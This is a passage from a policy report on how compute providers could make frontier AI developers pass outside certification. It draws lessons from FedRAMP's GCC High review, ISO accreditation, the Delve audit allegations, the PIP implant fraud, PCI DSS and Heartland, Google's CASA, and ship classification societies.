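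On its main new route, FedRAMP has therefore stopped asking for an overall verdict, whereas a compute provider would receive little besides a verdict. FedRAMP may have made the change more because of the 2022 law than because of bad experience with verdicts. The change is also too recent to judge, since FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the old moderate level, only on 2 November 2026. But it shows that a scheme can have one firm gather the evidence and a separate body decide.

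### Microsoft's GCC High

A long dispute over Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) shows why that separation can matter. GCC High is a version of the company's email, meeting and office software for sensitive government data. In 2026 ProPublica used internal memos, emails, minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to reconstruct how GCC High won FedRAMP's approval.

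Microsoft hired an assessor, as the rules required, and the Justice Department then did its own review. The department approved GCC High in early 2020 and deployed it soon after. This also put the product on the Marketplace as "in process", and other agencies could use it before FedRAMP finished its review.

FedRAMP's reviewers began their work in April 2020. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption begins and ends. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams, so there was always something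 missing from the ones Microsoft drew.

Microsoft's assessors apparently had the same trouble. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Coalfire and its successor Kratos both admitted privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information for a proper assessment, yet both recommended the product. They made the admissions through a confidential channel that FedRAMP encouraged for criticism assessors would not share with clients or put in official reports. People who had worked with the programme said the channel revealed problems the government might never have heard about, but admitted that it undermined the idea of an independent assessor.

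FedRAMP thought Kratos should challenge Microsoft more, so it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. It told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it knew of no back channel. The GSA would not discuss the back channel, but said that an assessor should record such problems as formal findings. It also denied that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their professional obligations. In November 2026 the Marketplace still listed Kratos as an assessor, with 50 assessments.

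In the summer of 2023 the White House told FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, that Chinese hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already approved. Conrad came away believing that he had support for holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October he ended the review of GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still lacked the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted approval, it would have to start again. (The 480 hours amount to twelve weeks' work for one person, so the reviewers had probably spent much of those three years waiting for answers.)

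Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department, for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. Rogers had approved GCC High herself in 2020. Without FedRAMP's approval, she would have been answerable if hackers broke into it. The department also used the product everywhere and could not easily replace it. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company said her hiring had no connection with the approval and that she stood by her department's evaluation.

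Bergin argued, reasonably, that if FedRAMP would not accept an assessor's answer, it should take that up with the assessor, since FedRAMP decides who may act as one. But according to the former reviewer, the formal answer left out what the assessors believed. A relying party that received only their recommendation would have had no reason to hesitate.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It nevertheless concluded that refusing approval would disrupt the agencies already using GCC High, and that approval with continued oversight was the better option. FedRAMP approved the product on 26 December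 2024, with a cover report warning agencies about the product's deficiencies and unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation throughout, had fixed, where possible, the problems FedRAMP found, and had met the conditions of its approval. It said it never received the second team's conclusions. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but defended FedRAMP in general, pointing to reforms since 2020. It said the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

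The account of the assessors' private admissions comes largely from one former reviewer, and Kratos disputes it. The evidence for the later events is better because it includes Conrad's email and the second team's written summary. None of this evidence proves that GCC High was insecure. FedRAMP approved the product without establishing whether it was secure, which is a different failure from passing a product that should have failed, and may be harder to detect afterwards. We also can't estimate how often this happens among hundreds of approvals from one case, which ProPublica investigated because it went badly.

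The approval process had not revealed that engineers based in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's government systems, including GCC High. Justice Department officials learned this from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. The security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

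### How far the comparison carries

In both FedRAMP and the proposed arrangement, the company being examined pays an accredited assessor, but the two differ in ways that affect how well such an assessor would work.

| | FedRAMP | Certifier for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examined company | Vendor selling to an agency | Developer renting from a provider |
| Relying party | Agency, whose own data is at risk | Compute provider, while most of the harm could fall on others |
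| Standard | Detailed catalogue of security controls | Usable security measures, but no agreed criteria for dangerous skills |
| Second reader of the evidence | The agency and FedRAMP | Nobody, unless the scheme adds one |
| What the relying party sees | The assessment file | Result, scope and expiry date |

FedRAMP's controls cover areas like encryption, access rights and network boundaries. Much of this would help protect Tarn's weights, but it would not help a certifier decide how hard to try to draw out a model's skill at making weapons. Even with a detailed catalogue of controls, FedRAMP and Microsoft argued for years about how much a diagram should show. Since 2026 FedRAMP has told assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", requirements they can't find in writing. This protects vendors from arbitrary demands and answers Bergin's complaint. The same policy would be risky for frontier AI,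 because the most worrying discovery might be one that nobody had thought to put in the standard. The scheme owner could forbid certifiers to fail a developer on an unwritten rule, but require them to report any unlisted danger so that the owner can amend the standard quickly.

The standard must also say what happens when a developer doesn't supply enough evidence. FedRAMP kept its review of GCC High open, and use of the product spread in the meantime. Tarn's certifier should have a deadline, after which "could not determine" counts as a refusal to certify. This would give Tarn a strong reason to produce its diagrams on time. The scheme owner would have to specify the required evidence in advance, so that a certifier couldn't fail Tarn merely by asking for one more document.

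### Who would read the certifier's evidence

In the GCC High case, FedRAMP's reviewers noticed what was missing because they read the evidence themselves. In the proposed arrangement, nobody would review the certifier's evidence. If Tarn's certifier could not see inside part of Tarn's network but recommended Tarn anyway, the provider would release the chips.

The provider can't take the role without seeing Tarn's secrets. A government body such as CAISI, the US testing centre, could read the file instead, or the scheme owner could employ a few reviewers of its own. Either way, the reviewers should work on Tarn's premises where they can. They should also have the power to refuse a certificate, because a reviewer who can only comment would be easy to ignore.

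Such a reviewer needs funding. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. That is about $18,000 for each of its 557 certified services. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. At $1 million per developer, a reviewer for five frontier developers would need half of FedRAMP's budget.

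A confidential channel would also be useful, provided that warnings led to action. If a certifier reported that Tarn was withholding access logs, the scheme owner could order a back-check without saying why, and random back-checks of other developers would keep Tarn from guessing that its certifier had complained. At FedRAMP, the warnings led to more questions for Microsoft, but the formal recommendations stood and agencies kept adopting the product.

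A reviewer would not catch everything, because a company can deceive both the assessor and the reviewer. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, over its cloud platform. The department alleges that she hid the product's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture faces no charges and says it brought the matter to the government's attention. Tarn's employees might have less to fear, because a false attestation in a private contract may not carry the same legal risks as a false statement to a federal agency.

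### Whether a provider would cut off a customer it needs

The Justice Department stood to benefit from a strict review of GCC High because its own records were at risk. Once it depended on the product, it cared more about getting it approved than about finding out whether it was secure. A compute provider would have less interest in a strict review from the start. If thieves used Tarn's stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the damage.

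The provider would also have more to lose, because contracts like Anthropic's are so large. Making Tarn pay rent during a suspension gives the provider one less reason to be lenient, but it would still have a reason if it owned shares in the developer, or resold the developer's models to companies that would complain if the models stopped working. A provider could also keep such a customer without deceiving anyone, by accepting a certificate with a long list of exclusions.

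FedRAMP could not refuse GCC High without affecting agencies already working with it, but a compute provider can refuse chips for the next training run while leaving the developer's existing models online. Nobody outside the developer depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the condition is most credible before a run begins. It gets harder to enforce with each month of training, and is hardest to enforce once the provider's own customers use the finished model. Tarn's first certificate should therefore be final before 1 June, with no "in process" status that lets the developer start using the chips early.

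Temporary certificates need the same care. Young allowed agencies to try out a service for up to twelve months before its full approval, and for longer if the vendor was still going through the process. A developer with a similar exception could train an entire model before anyone decided whether it had passed.

Any scheme that starts now will face the problem FedRAMP had with GCC High, because the largest developers already use the chips. Providers could apply the condition to new orders first and set a fixed date for existing customers. They would still be tempted to postpone that date for their biggest customers, and since only the provider and the developer are parties to the contract, the two could agree to waive the condition. A scheme can't prevent waivers by itself, but it could make them embarrassing if providers that join promised to report every large run they allow without a valid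 certificate and the public register named both companies. Only agencies that read the file saw the warning in FedRAMP's cover report, and the public learned of the reviewers' doubts more than a year after the approval.

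## What ISO accreditation guarantees and where certificates have failed

FedRAMP vets cloud services for one government, but an older, private certification system works across borders. A scheme for frontier developers could use that system instead of building everything from scratch. The system uses standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes many of them with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Certifiers, not ISO, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers and check one another.

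### How the chain works

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) notes that a certifier typically needs accreditation before its certificates count as legitimate. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the British accreditation body, and the United States has several. The International Accreditation Forum set up recognition arrangements under which a team from other accreditation bodies visits each member, reads its files and watches its assessors at work. If the member passes, the others agree to treat its accreditations as equal to their own. A certificate from an accredited certifier in India should then carry the same weight as one from an accredited certifier in Britain.

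Three standards govern the links in this chain.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess certifiers, and when they suspend or withdraw accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors' competence, impartiality, and how often the certifier must return |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | How they evaluate a product against set requirements and keep checking it |

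(FedRAMP's assessors come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020.)

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, records and reviews a company uses to run part of its business. At a bicycle helmet factory, a management system certifier would check whether the factory has a procedure for testing helmets, follows it and corrects the causes of failures. A product certifier would drop helmets onto an anvil and certify the model if it passed.

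For example, the Dutch certifier DEKRA has certified that Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity Europe's management system meets ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, for work such as auditing, training and software development. A customer can infer that the company manages security in an orderly way, but not that any particular program it has written is secure.

Accreditation is also limited to specific standards. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for the certifier Schellman listed only ISO/IEC 27001. The American accreditation body ANAB records that DNV's American certification business applied in February 2024 for accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and withdrew the application that November. A respected, accredited certifier can therefore lack accreditation for the certificate a compute provider is considering.

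Accreditation also doesn't prove that a certifier has a long record. IAS, another American accreditation body, first accredited the certifier Securisea CB in June 2026, on a four-year cycle with periodic assessments (IAS, 2026). At such assessments, the accreditation body reads a sample of the certifier's files and observes some audits, so certifiers issue most certificates without the accreditation body having seen the evidence.

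ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats the client's fee as a threat to impartiality. It forbids certifiers from selling management system consulting and bars anyone who took part in the audit from deciding on the certificate, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

Public records of how certifiers are disciplined contain little information. ANAB lists seven suspensions of certifiers' accreditations between October 2022 and October 2025. The stated reason is "voluntary" for six and "financial" for the other, and four of the seven ended in withdrawal. A compute provider could not tell from the list whether a certifier with a voluntary suspension had dropped an unprofitable line of business or had stepped aside before anyone could find fault with its audits.

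### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company must decide which of its activities its AI management system covers, adopt an AI policy, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then chooses safeguards, comparing them with a list of 38 in the standard and justifying any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

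The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group, which included people from universities, audit firms and technology companies, criticized that freedom. It found that early management standards for AI focused on how a company makes and carries out decisions, and gave little direction on whether to aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought governments should set the aims, because otherwise certifiers don't know what to look for and buyers can't compare certificates.

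ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for the certifiers. Their auditors must understand AI as well as auditing, and certifiers must allow enough audit time for the company's size and the complexity of its AI systems. This should stop a firm that knows only office security from certifying an AI laboratory, but the standard doesn't give auditors a test that a model must pass.

Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO 42001 certificate covering four of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one from Schellman in January 2025. Google Cloud and Microsoft have also announced certificates for some of their products. A cloud company's certificate covers only the services it lists, not the models customers train on rented chips. The lists change, so a provider should check the current scope rather than rely on an announcement.

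Suppose Tarn obtains an ISO 42001 certificate. Tarn's procedure requires a test of whether each new model can break into computer networks, a written result, and a decision by a named executive. Tarn's team spends two days on the test and finds little, and the executive signs. The certifier sees that Tarn followed its procedure and finds no fault. A better-equipped team might have found much more, so the certificate could be accurate even though the model is dangerous.

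Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier returns about once a year, so Tarn's four-month run could begin and end between two visits.

A 42001 certificate could still save work. Tarn's first certificate under the provider's scheme covers security and readiness to test, and a 42001 auditor already collects much of the evidence for readiness (named staff, a plan, and records of how Tarn followed the last plan). The Schwartz Reisman Institute argues that useful early schemes can start from existing management standards. The second certificate, which covers completed tests of the new model, is closer to product certification under ISO/IEC 17065. The scheme owner would need requirements as definite as those of the anvil drop test, and nobody has yet agreed on such requirements for dangerous skills.

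### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to get companies through security audits in days. It had reached a $300 million valuation by March 2026, when an anonymous former client accused it of fraud, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Most of the accusation concerns SOC 2 reports, which are not ISO certificates. For a SOC 2 report, a firm of certified public accountants examines a company's security measures and writes an opinion on them. The accounting profession supervises this work itself, without an ISO accreditation body. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that firms enrolled in the American accountants' programme must have a peer review every three years. A firm could sign hundreds of reports between two reviews. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer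 reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for reviewers on the risks created by the growing number of SOC 2 reports.

The evidence came from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open, with links to clients' draft reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO/IEC 27001. The same sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were of the type based on testing security measures over a period of months. All 259 gave the same reasons why four measures could not be tested, including that the client had lost no customers and made no significant staff changes. If each client independently had just a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about two in a million.

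Some draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems. Delve explains part of this by saying that its documents are templates, meant only as a starting point. Auditors do reuse wording, and a draft is weak evidence if the auditor later rewrites it. DeepDelver answers that the final reports matched the drafts, and shows the comparison for a few clients. In one case the only change was the auditor's digital signature. If the other final reports also matched their drafts, the template explanation fails, because an auditor's findings about each client can't come from a template.

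DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO/IEC 27001, and that both firms operated from India, used American addresses and signed what Delve gave them. A Gradient director reportedly offered both audits together for less than $2,000. The Gujarat plants also paid their auditors less than a proper audit cost, and back-checks there showed that the audits were poor.

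The case against the ISO certificates is weaker than the case against the SOC 2 reports. The 81 ISO files were registration forms, so comparing their text can't show what Gradient examined. Working from India isn't a fault, since the recognition arrangements exist so that a certifier's country doesn't matter. Anyone relying on a certificate would need to know whether a recognised accreditation body had accredited Gradient for ISO/IEC 27001, and whether Gradient's auditors had looked at the client's evidence.

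Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that customers can choose their own auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). On 3 April the founders called the posts a smear campaign. Delve said the same day that it had found evidence of a breach involving a malicious actor who posed as a customer, according to Infinity Compliance. The accuser's motives and methods don't settle whether the reports were genuine. On 4 April the chief executive conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company offered free new audits and removed substandard audit firms from its network, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

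In May, Chio (2026) stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. No court, regulator or accreditation body is known to have made a finding since. Chio runs a company that sells checks on vendors, so he has an interest in doubting SOC 2.

DeepDelver's account of how customers used the reports may matter most to a compute provider. Many large companies that bought from DeepDelver's employer reportedly never looked at its report and only noted that it had one. Others found the problem by asking for the latest risk assessment and penetration test results, which the employer could not honestly supply, and it lost several deals. A provider that receives only a certificate's result, scope and expiry date can't ask for such evidence, so someone else has to request it.

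Careful auditors may not be enough either. DeepDelver thought another firm, Prescient, had written its own tests for a Delve client and had probably been misled. Prescient's report repeated the client's description of its own security, including measures Prescient had not tested. Tarn's certificate should therefore list only what the certifier tested.

### The PIP breast implants

Courts have ruled at length on a certifier's part in an older fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose silicone breast implants were given to roughly 300,000 women in dozens of countries. European law required PIP to have the implants' design and quality system approved by a notified body, a certifier that governments designate to check products such as medical devices, before it could sell them. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland.

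TÜV Rheinland approved a design that called for medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel, and its founder told police he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and a French court convicted the founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, but did not examine its business records or have the implants tested. The law required notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to assess the quality system, examine the design and inspect the manufacturer periodically. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that they had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or read business records. But the court also held that once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply,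 it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

The court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, and left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from them. National courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to suspect PIP. In France, a Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The certifier has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it.

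Liability that arrives so late is a weak deterrent, because delay shrinks L in the earlier condition for honest reporting, p × L > g. If a certifier discounts future money at 5% a year, damages due eleven years after discovery are worth only 58% of their face value to it. By then, the managers who decided to be lenient may have left. A certifier that missed a fraud may also owe no damages at all, depending on the country and on what it had reason to suspect.

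The German outcome gives certifiers an incentive to look less closely, because having fewer reasons for suspicion leaves them with fewer duties. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices addressed this by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. Tarn's contract should give its certifier a similar right. A visit every five years would be useless for a four-month run, so the certifier would need to be able to arrive unannounced on any day the chips are in use.

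Purchase records could also have raised suspicion, since a factory that sells more implants than its purchases of approved gel could fill must be using something else. A certifier could make a comparable check for AI with records the compute provider already holds. If Tarn's logs account for a run of 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations but the provider's billing shows enough chip time for 1.3 × 10²⁶, the certifier should ask what the remaining chip time was used for. Tarn can't alter the provider's records, so they are more useful to the certifier than most of the evidence Tarn supplies.

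### What to check before relying on a certificate

A provider with no safety expertise can do the first three of these checks itself. The other two need someone who is allowed to see Tarn's evidence, such as the additional reviewer suggested by the FedRAMP experience.

| Check | Where to look | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The accreditation body's own register | The certifier has accreditation, but for a different standard |
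| Scope | The certificate and its annexes | It covers a product or subsidiary, but not the site or the training run |
| Date | The certifier's register, on the day the chips start and throughout the run | The certificate has expired, or the certifier has suspended it |
| Methods | The certifier's testing plan and working papers | Every visit was announced, or the developer chose all the samples |
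| Full report | The complete report, read at the developer's premises if necessary | The conclusions are older than the evidence, or match another client's word for word |

Reading the certificate isn't enough to check the date, because a suspended certificate looks the same on paper. According to the certifier Brand Compliance, a certificate isn't valid while it is suspended, even if the company later fixes the problem and gets it back.

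To check an auditor's methods, IANS recommends getting written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. It also recommends asking how many clients the auditor has and whether it does business with the company that supplied the compliance software. A frontier developer may well use such software to collect its evidence, in which case the reviewer should find out whether the certifier examined Tarn's systems directly or only what the software displayed.

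The reviewer should also compare reports on several developers. Each Delve client had seen only its own report, which looked plausible, and somebody noticed the repetition when comparing hundreds of them. Five frontier developers would provide far fewer reports to compare, but two developers with different security systems should never receive identically worded findings.

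## Private companies that already make customers pass outside assessments

Card networks, Google and marine insurers each control something other businesses can hardly do without, and each makes access to it depend on an outside inspection. They resemble compute providers more closely than FedRAMP does, because they impose the condition through their own contracts and can lose money by turning customers away.

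### Payment cards

A shop that accepts cards usually has a contract with a bank, called an acquirer, that collects its card payments, rather than with Visa or Mastercard. The bank has a contract with the card networks, whose rules require it to make its merchants protect card data. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) lists the required measures in twelve groups, ranging from firewalls to regular security tests. Five card networks founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard and approve assessors. The council leaves sanctions to others and is "not involved with the enforcement of compliance", according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

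A merchant can't avoid the standard by changing banks, because every acquiring bank has the same obligation. Mastercard also keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that banks have dropped, and acquiring banks check it before they accept a new merchant. Failure to meet the security standard is one of the reasons a bank can record for dropping a merchant. The public register of certificates could similarly stop AI developers from avoiding certification by changing compute providers, if every provider had to check it.

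Merchants choose and pay their assessors. The PCI Security Standards Council tightened its rules on assessors' independence, conflicts of interest, background checks and working papers in 2015, according to the change log in its *QSA Qualification Requirements v4.0*. The council can put a weak assessor into remediation, a period of supervised improvement. Its *QSA Remediation Statement* lists reasons ranging from poor documentation in a series of reports to a lapsed insurance policy. In the same statement, the council expresses "full confidence" in every assessor on its website. A bank relying on this statement could not tell whether a firm had missed serious weaknesses or let its insurance lapse.

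The checks depend mainly on a merchant's size. Visa and Mastercard put merchants with more than six million transactions a year in level 1, according to UBC, a Canadian university that accepts card payments. Visa requires its largest merchants to file a compliance report every year and have a network scan every quarter. An outside assessor can write the report, or the merchant's own auditor can if a company officer signs it. Smaller merchants generally assess themselves with a questionnaire.

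Visa is stricter with companies that handle card data for others. In its *Data Security Compliance Service Providers*, Visa asks the larger ones for a yearly attestation from an outside assessor, and Visa may demand the full report behind it. Outside processors that handle payments for Visa's member banks have to send the full report every year and whenever they request a new connection. Visa can read these reports without alarming most of its customers because it doesn't compete with them. A hyperscaler that demanded the full report on a rival AI developer would bring back the problem the certifier was meant to solve.

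A network punishes non-compliance by fining the bank, which normally passes the fine on to the merchant. The bank can also treat a small merchant as level 1 after a breach, and can eventually stop processing the merchant's payments. An underwriter quoted in LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations Unknown and Misunderstood* (2013) said that merchants often sign agreements they don't really understand, and that losses after a breach can be much larger than the fines.

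### Companies that passed and then fell short

Most companies don't stay compliant for the whole year after they pass. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that, in draft assessments made some months before the yearly deadline, the share of organisations with every required measure in place fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023. Nearly all of these organisations had passed before. Most of the gaps were small, with an average of 4.5% of the required measures missing in 2023. Organisations did worst on regular security testing, which is how they would discover their other lapses.

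The fall in 2023 is somewhat uncertain because the samples seem to have been small. Verizon's percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 organisations in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and only 34 in 2022. Verizon also suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard took up companies' time. It sells security assessments, so it has an interest in finding problems. Still, more than half of the organisations fell short of full compliance in every year from 2018 to 2023, so a yearly visit seems inadequate for a scheme that needs continuous compliance.

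Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that passed card payments between merchants and banks, had a report of compliance from an assessor, Trustwave, when thieves stole more than 88 million card numbers from it in 2008. Trustwave prepared the report from January to April of that year, interviewing 18 employees and reading 17 documents.

Heartland had an office network and a separate network for card data, and the standard applied mainly to the card network. In December 2007 a hacker broke into a payroll program on the office network. Heartland noticed within two days but didn't remove all the malicious software. According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland told its assessor only that it had found a weakness, not that somebody had exploited it. At least three connections still joined the two networks, and the intruder reached the card network by 14 May 2008. Trustwave's scans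 had left out the payroll program because it was supposed to be on a separate network. Under the scanning rules, the scanned company was ultimately responsible for deciding what to include.

Whether Trustwave gave Heartland a false pass is disputed. Visa later decided that the payroll weakness and the connections between the networks had violated the standard. It refused to accept Trustwave's report as proof of compliance, because investigators had examined Heartland more thoroughly after the theft. Trustwave had warned in its contract and report that a finding of compliance did not guarantee security. The report had kept Heartland in good standing with Visa, but did not protect it from liability after the theft.

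Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies in March 2009 but let it keep processing payments. It restored Heartland to the list within two months, after a new assessment. Cutting Heartland off would have disrupted card payments at well over 100,000 merchants that had done nothing wrong.

Trustwave stayed in the business too. In 2013 one of its card-breach investigators sat on a conference panel with an underwriter from Beazley, one of Heartland's insurers, according to LexisNexis. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that Beazley and another insurer sued Trustwave in 2018 for the $30 million they had paid Heartland. Trustwave told MSSP Alert that the claims were late and unwarranted. In 2019 a Delaware court dismissed most of them because the insurers had waited too long. In March 2024, by which time Trustwave had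 thrown away its working papers, the court found that the remaining claims depended on disputed facts and needed a trial.

Trustwave's 2007 contract with Heartland limited Trustwave's liability to cases of gross negligence and capped it at the fees Trustwave had received. The insurers dispute whether that limit is valid. In a separate case over a breach at Euronet, another payment company, a Delaware judge upheld Trustwave's disclaimers of implied warranties, JD Supra reported. Such terms reduce what a certifier loses when somebody discovers a false pass. The scheme owner should therefore set a minimum level of liability that a certifier can't contract out of, and make sure somebody keeps the working papers for as long as a claim is possible.

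### Apps that read Gmail

An app that sorts or backs up people's Gmail messages needs Google's permission to read them. In October 2018 Google announced that many apps seeking its most sensitive permissions, called restricted scopes, would have to pass an outside security assessment. Google's *Security Assessment* now requires a new assessment every year, after which the assessor gives the developer a Letter of Validation.

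Assessors follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), a framework from an industry group called the App Defense Alliance. CASA originally had three tiers. Tier 1 relied on the developer's own checks, Tier 2 added a laboratory's review, and in Tier 3 the laboratory tested the app more fully. According to DeepStrike's *Google CASA Security Assessment 2025*, two assurance levels have replaced the tiers, and Google assigns each app its level. But Leviathan Security, one of the authorised laboratories, says in *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* that the alliance decides which apps are risky enough for the higher level.

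A developer that hasn't passed the assessment still gets limited access. According to inbox.dog, a Gmail app that went through Tier 2, an app that hasn't passed can have at most 100 users, each of whom sees a warning screen. To lift the limit, inbox.dog had to get the whole app scanned by software, fix every weakness found and send Google a letter from an authorised laboratory.

In 2018 Google told developers to expect an assessment to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Developers of free and one-person apps complained that they could never earn that much back, and IFTTT, a service that links different apps, dropped several Gmail functions in 2019 rather than rebuild its systems to comply. CASA later made assessments cheaper, and small developers have reported paying a few hundred dollars for Tier 2. Kim's *My SaaS passed CASA Tier 2 Assessment and yours can too* is a guide written to encourage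 other small businesses to try the assessment.

Assessments may be cheaper partly because they cover less. App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* describes them as time-limited tests of the parts of an app that outsiders can reach. They leave out the cloud infrastructure and the messages between internal servers. The intruder at Heartland reached the card data through such internal connections. A similar test of the AI developer Tarn would miss most ways an employee could copy the model's weights.

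Laboratories also have reasons to keep developers happy. TAC Security, an authorised laboratory, advertises the "Fastest Turn Around Time with 100% Success Rate". It may have earned that rate honestly by helping every client fix its app until it passed. That would improve the apps, but the letter wouldn't distinguish a careful developer from one that needed five attempts. Bishop Fox's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) Revalidation Testing* tells returning clients that a second assessment is efficient because the laboratory can reuse its earlier work. This saves money, but it also gives the laboratory a repeat customer it wouldn't want to lose.

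### What Google learns and what it controls

Some of these apps compete with Google's own, such as email programs that are alternatives to Gmail. The laboratory sees a competing app's weaknesses, while Google needs only the laboratory's letter. But Google's reviewers ask developers to explain, with a demonstration video, why the app needs the data, and Google can see how many people connect the app to their accounts. The laboratory therefore protects an app's technical details but not its commercial ones, much as a certifier would for a developer that rents chips.

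Google has given up some control over the standard. It founded the App Defense Alliance in 2019 with three security companies, and in November 2023 it moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, where Meta and Microsoft help steer it. But Google still decides which data is restricted, which kinds of apps may access it and which apps need an assessment, and its own apps don't have to apply.

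Even with an independent laboratory and a shared standard, Google could use those remaining decisions to favour its own products. A hyperscaler could do the same if it chose how large a training run must be to need a certificate, or which customers are exempt. The scheme owner should make both decisions.

### Ships

Marine insurers could not inspect every ship themselves, so in 1760 those who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a society to grade the condition of ships. The insurers relied on the society's register and also controlled it. Shipowners disliked how it graded their ships and started a rival register in 1799. The two registers merged in 1834 to form what is now Lloyd's Register.

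About a dozen large classification societies cover most of the world's merchant shipping. They write technical rules for hulls and machinery, inspect ships at fixed intervals and certify those that comply. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Insurers commonly require a ship to keep its certificate, port authorities check the certificate, and many governments let the societies do official safety inspections for them.

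A ship owner facing an expensive repair could look for a classification society that asked for less. The oil tanker *Erika* changed societies in 1998, from Bureau Veritas to RINA, and broke in two off the French coast in December 1999. French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution, though the change doesn't prove that the owner wanted a more lenient inspector. To prevent owners from switching to avoid repairs, the largest societies have agreed that when a ship changes society, the new one must obtain the ship's record from the old one and make sure overdue repairs are done before it issues a full certificate.

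Port inspections added a check by people the shipowner doesn't choose. Since 1982 European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships, and inspectors can hold a dangerous ship in port until the owner repairs it. The authorities also publish how often they detain ships for faults that a classification society should have caught, and they inspect ships from poorly performing societies more often. The inspections therefore work like back-checks on the certifier. But they are usually short, and inspectors in several ports had boarded the *Erika* in the years before it sank without preventing the disaster.

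### What a compute provider could copy

The table compares the three schemes on the points that matter most to a compute provider.

| | Payment cards | Gmail data | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
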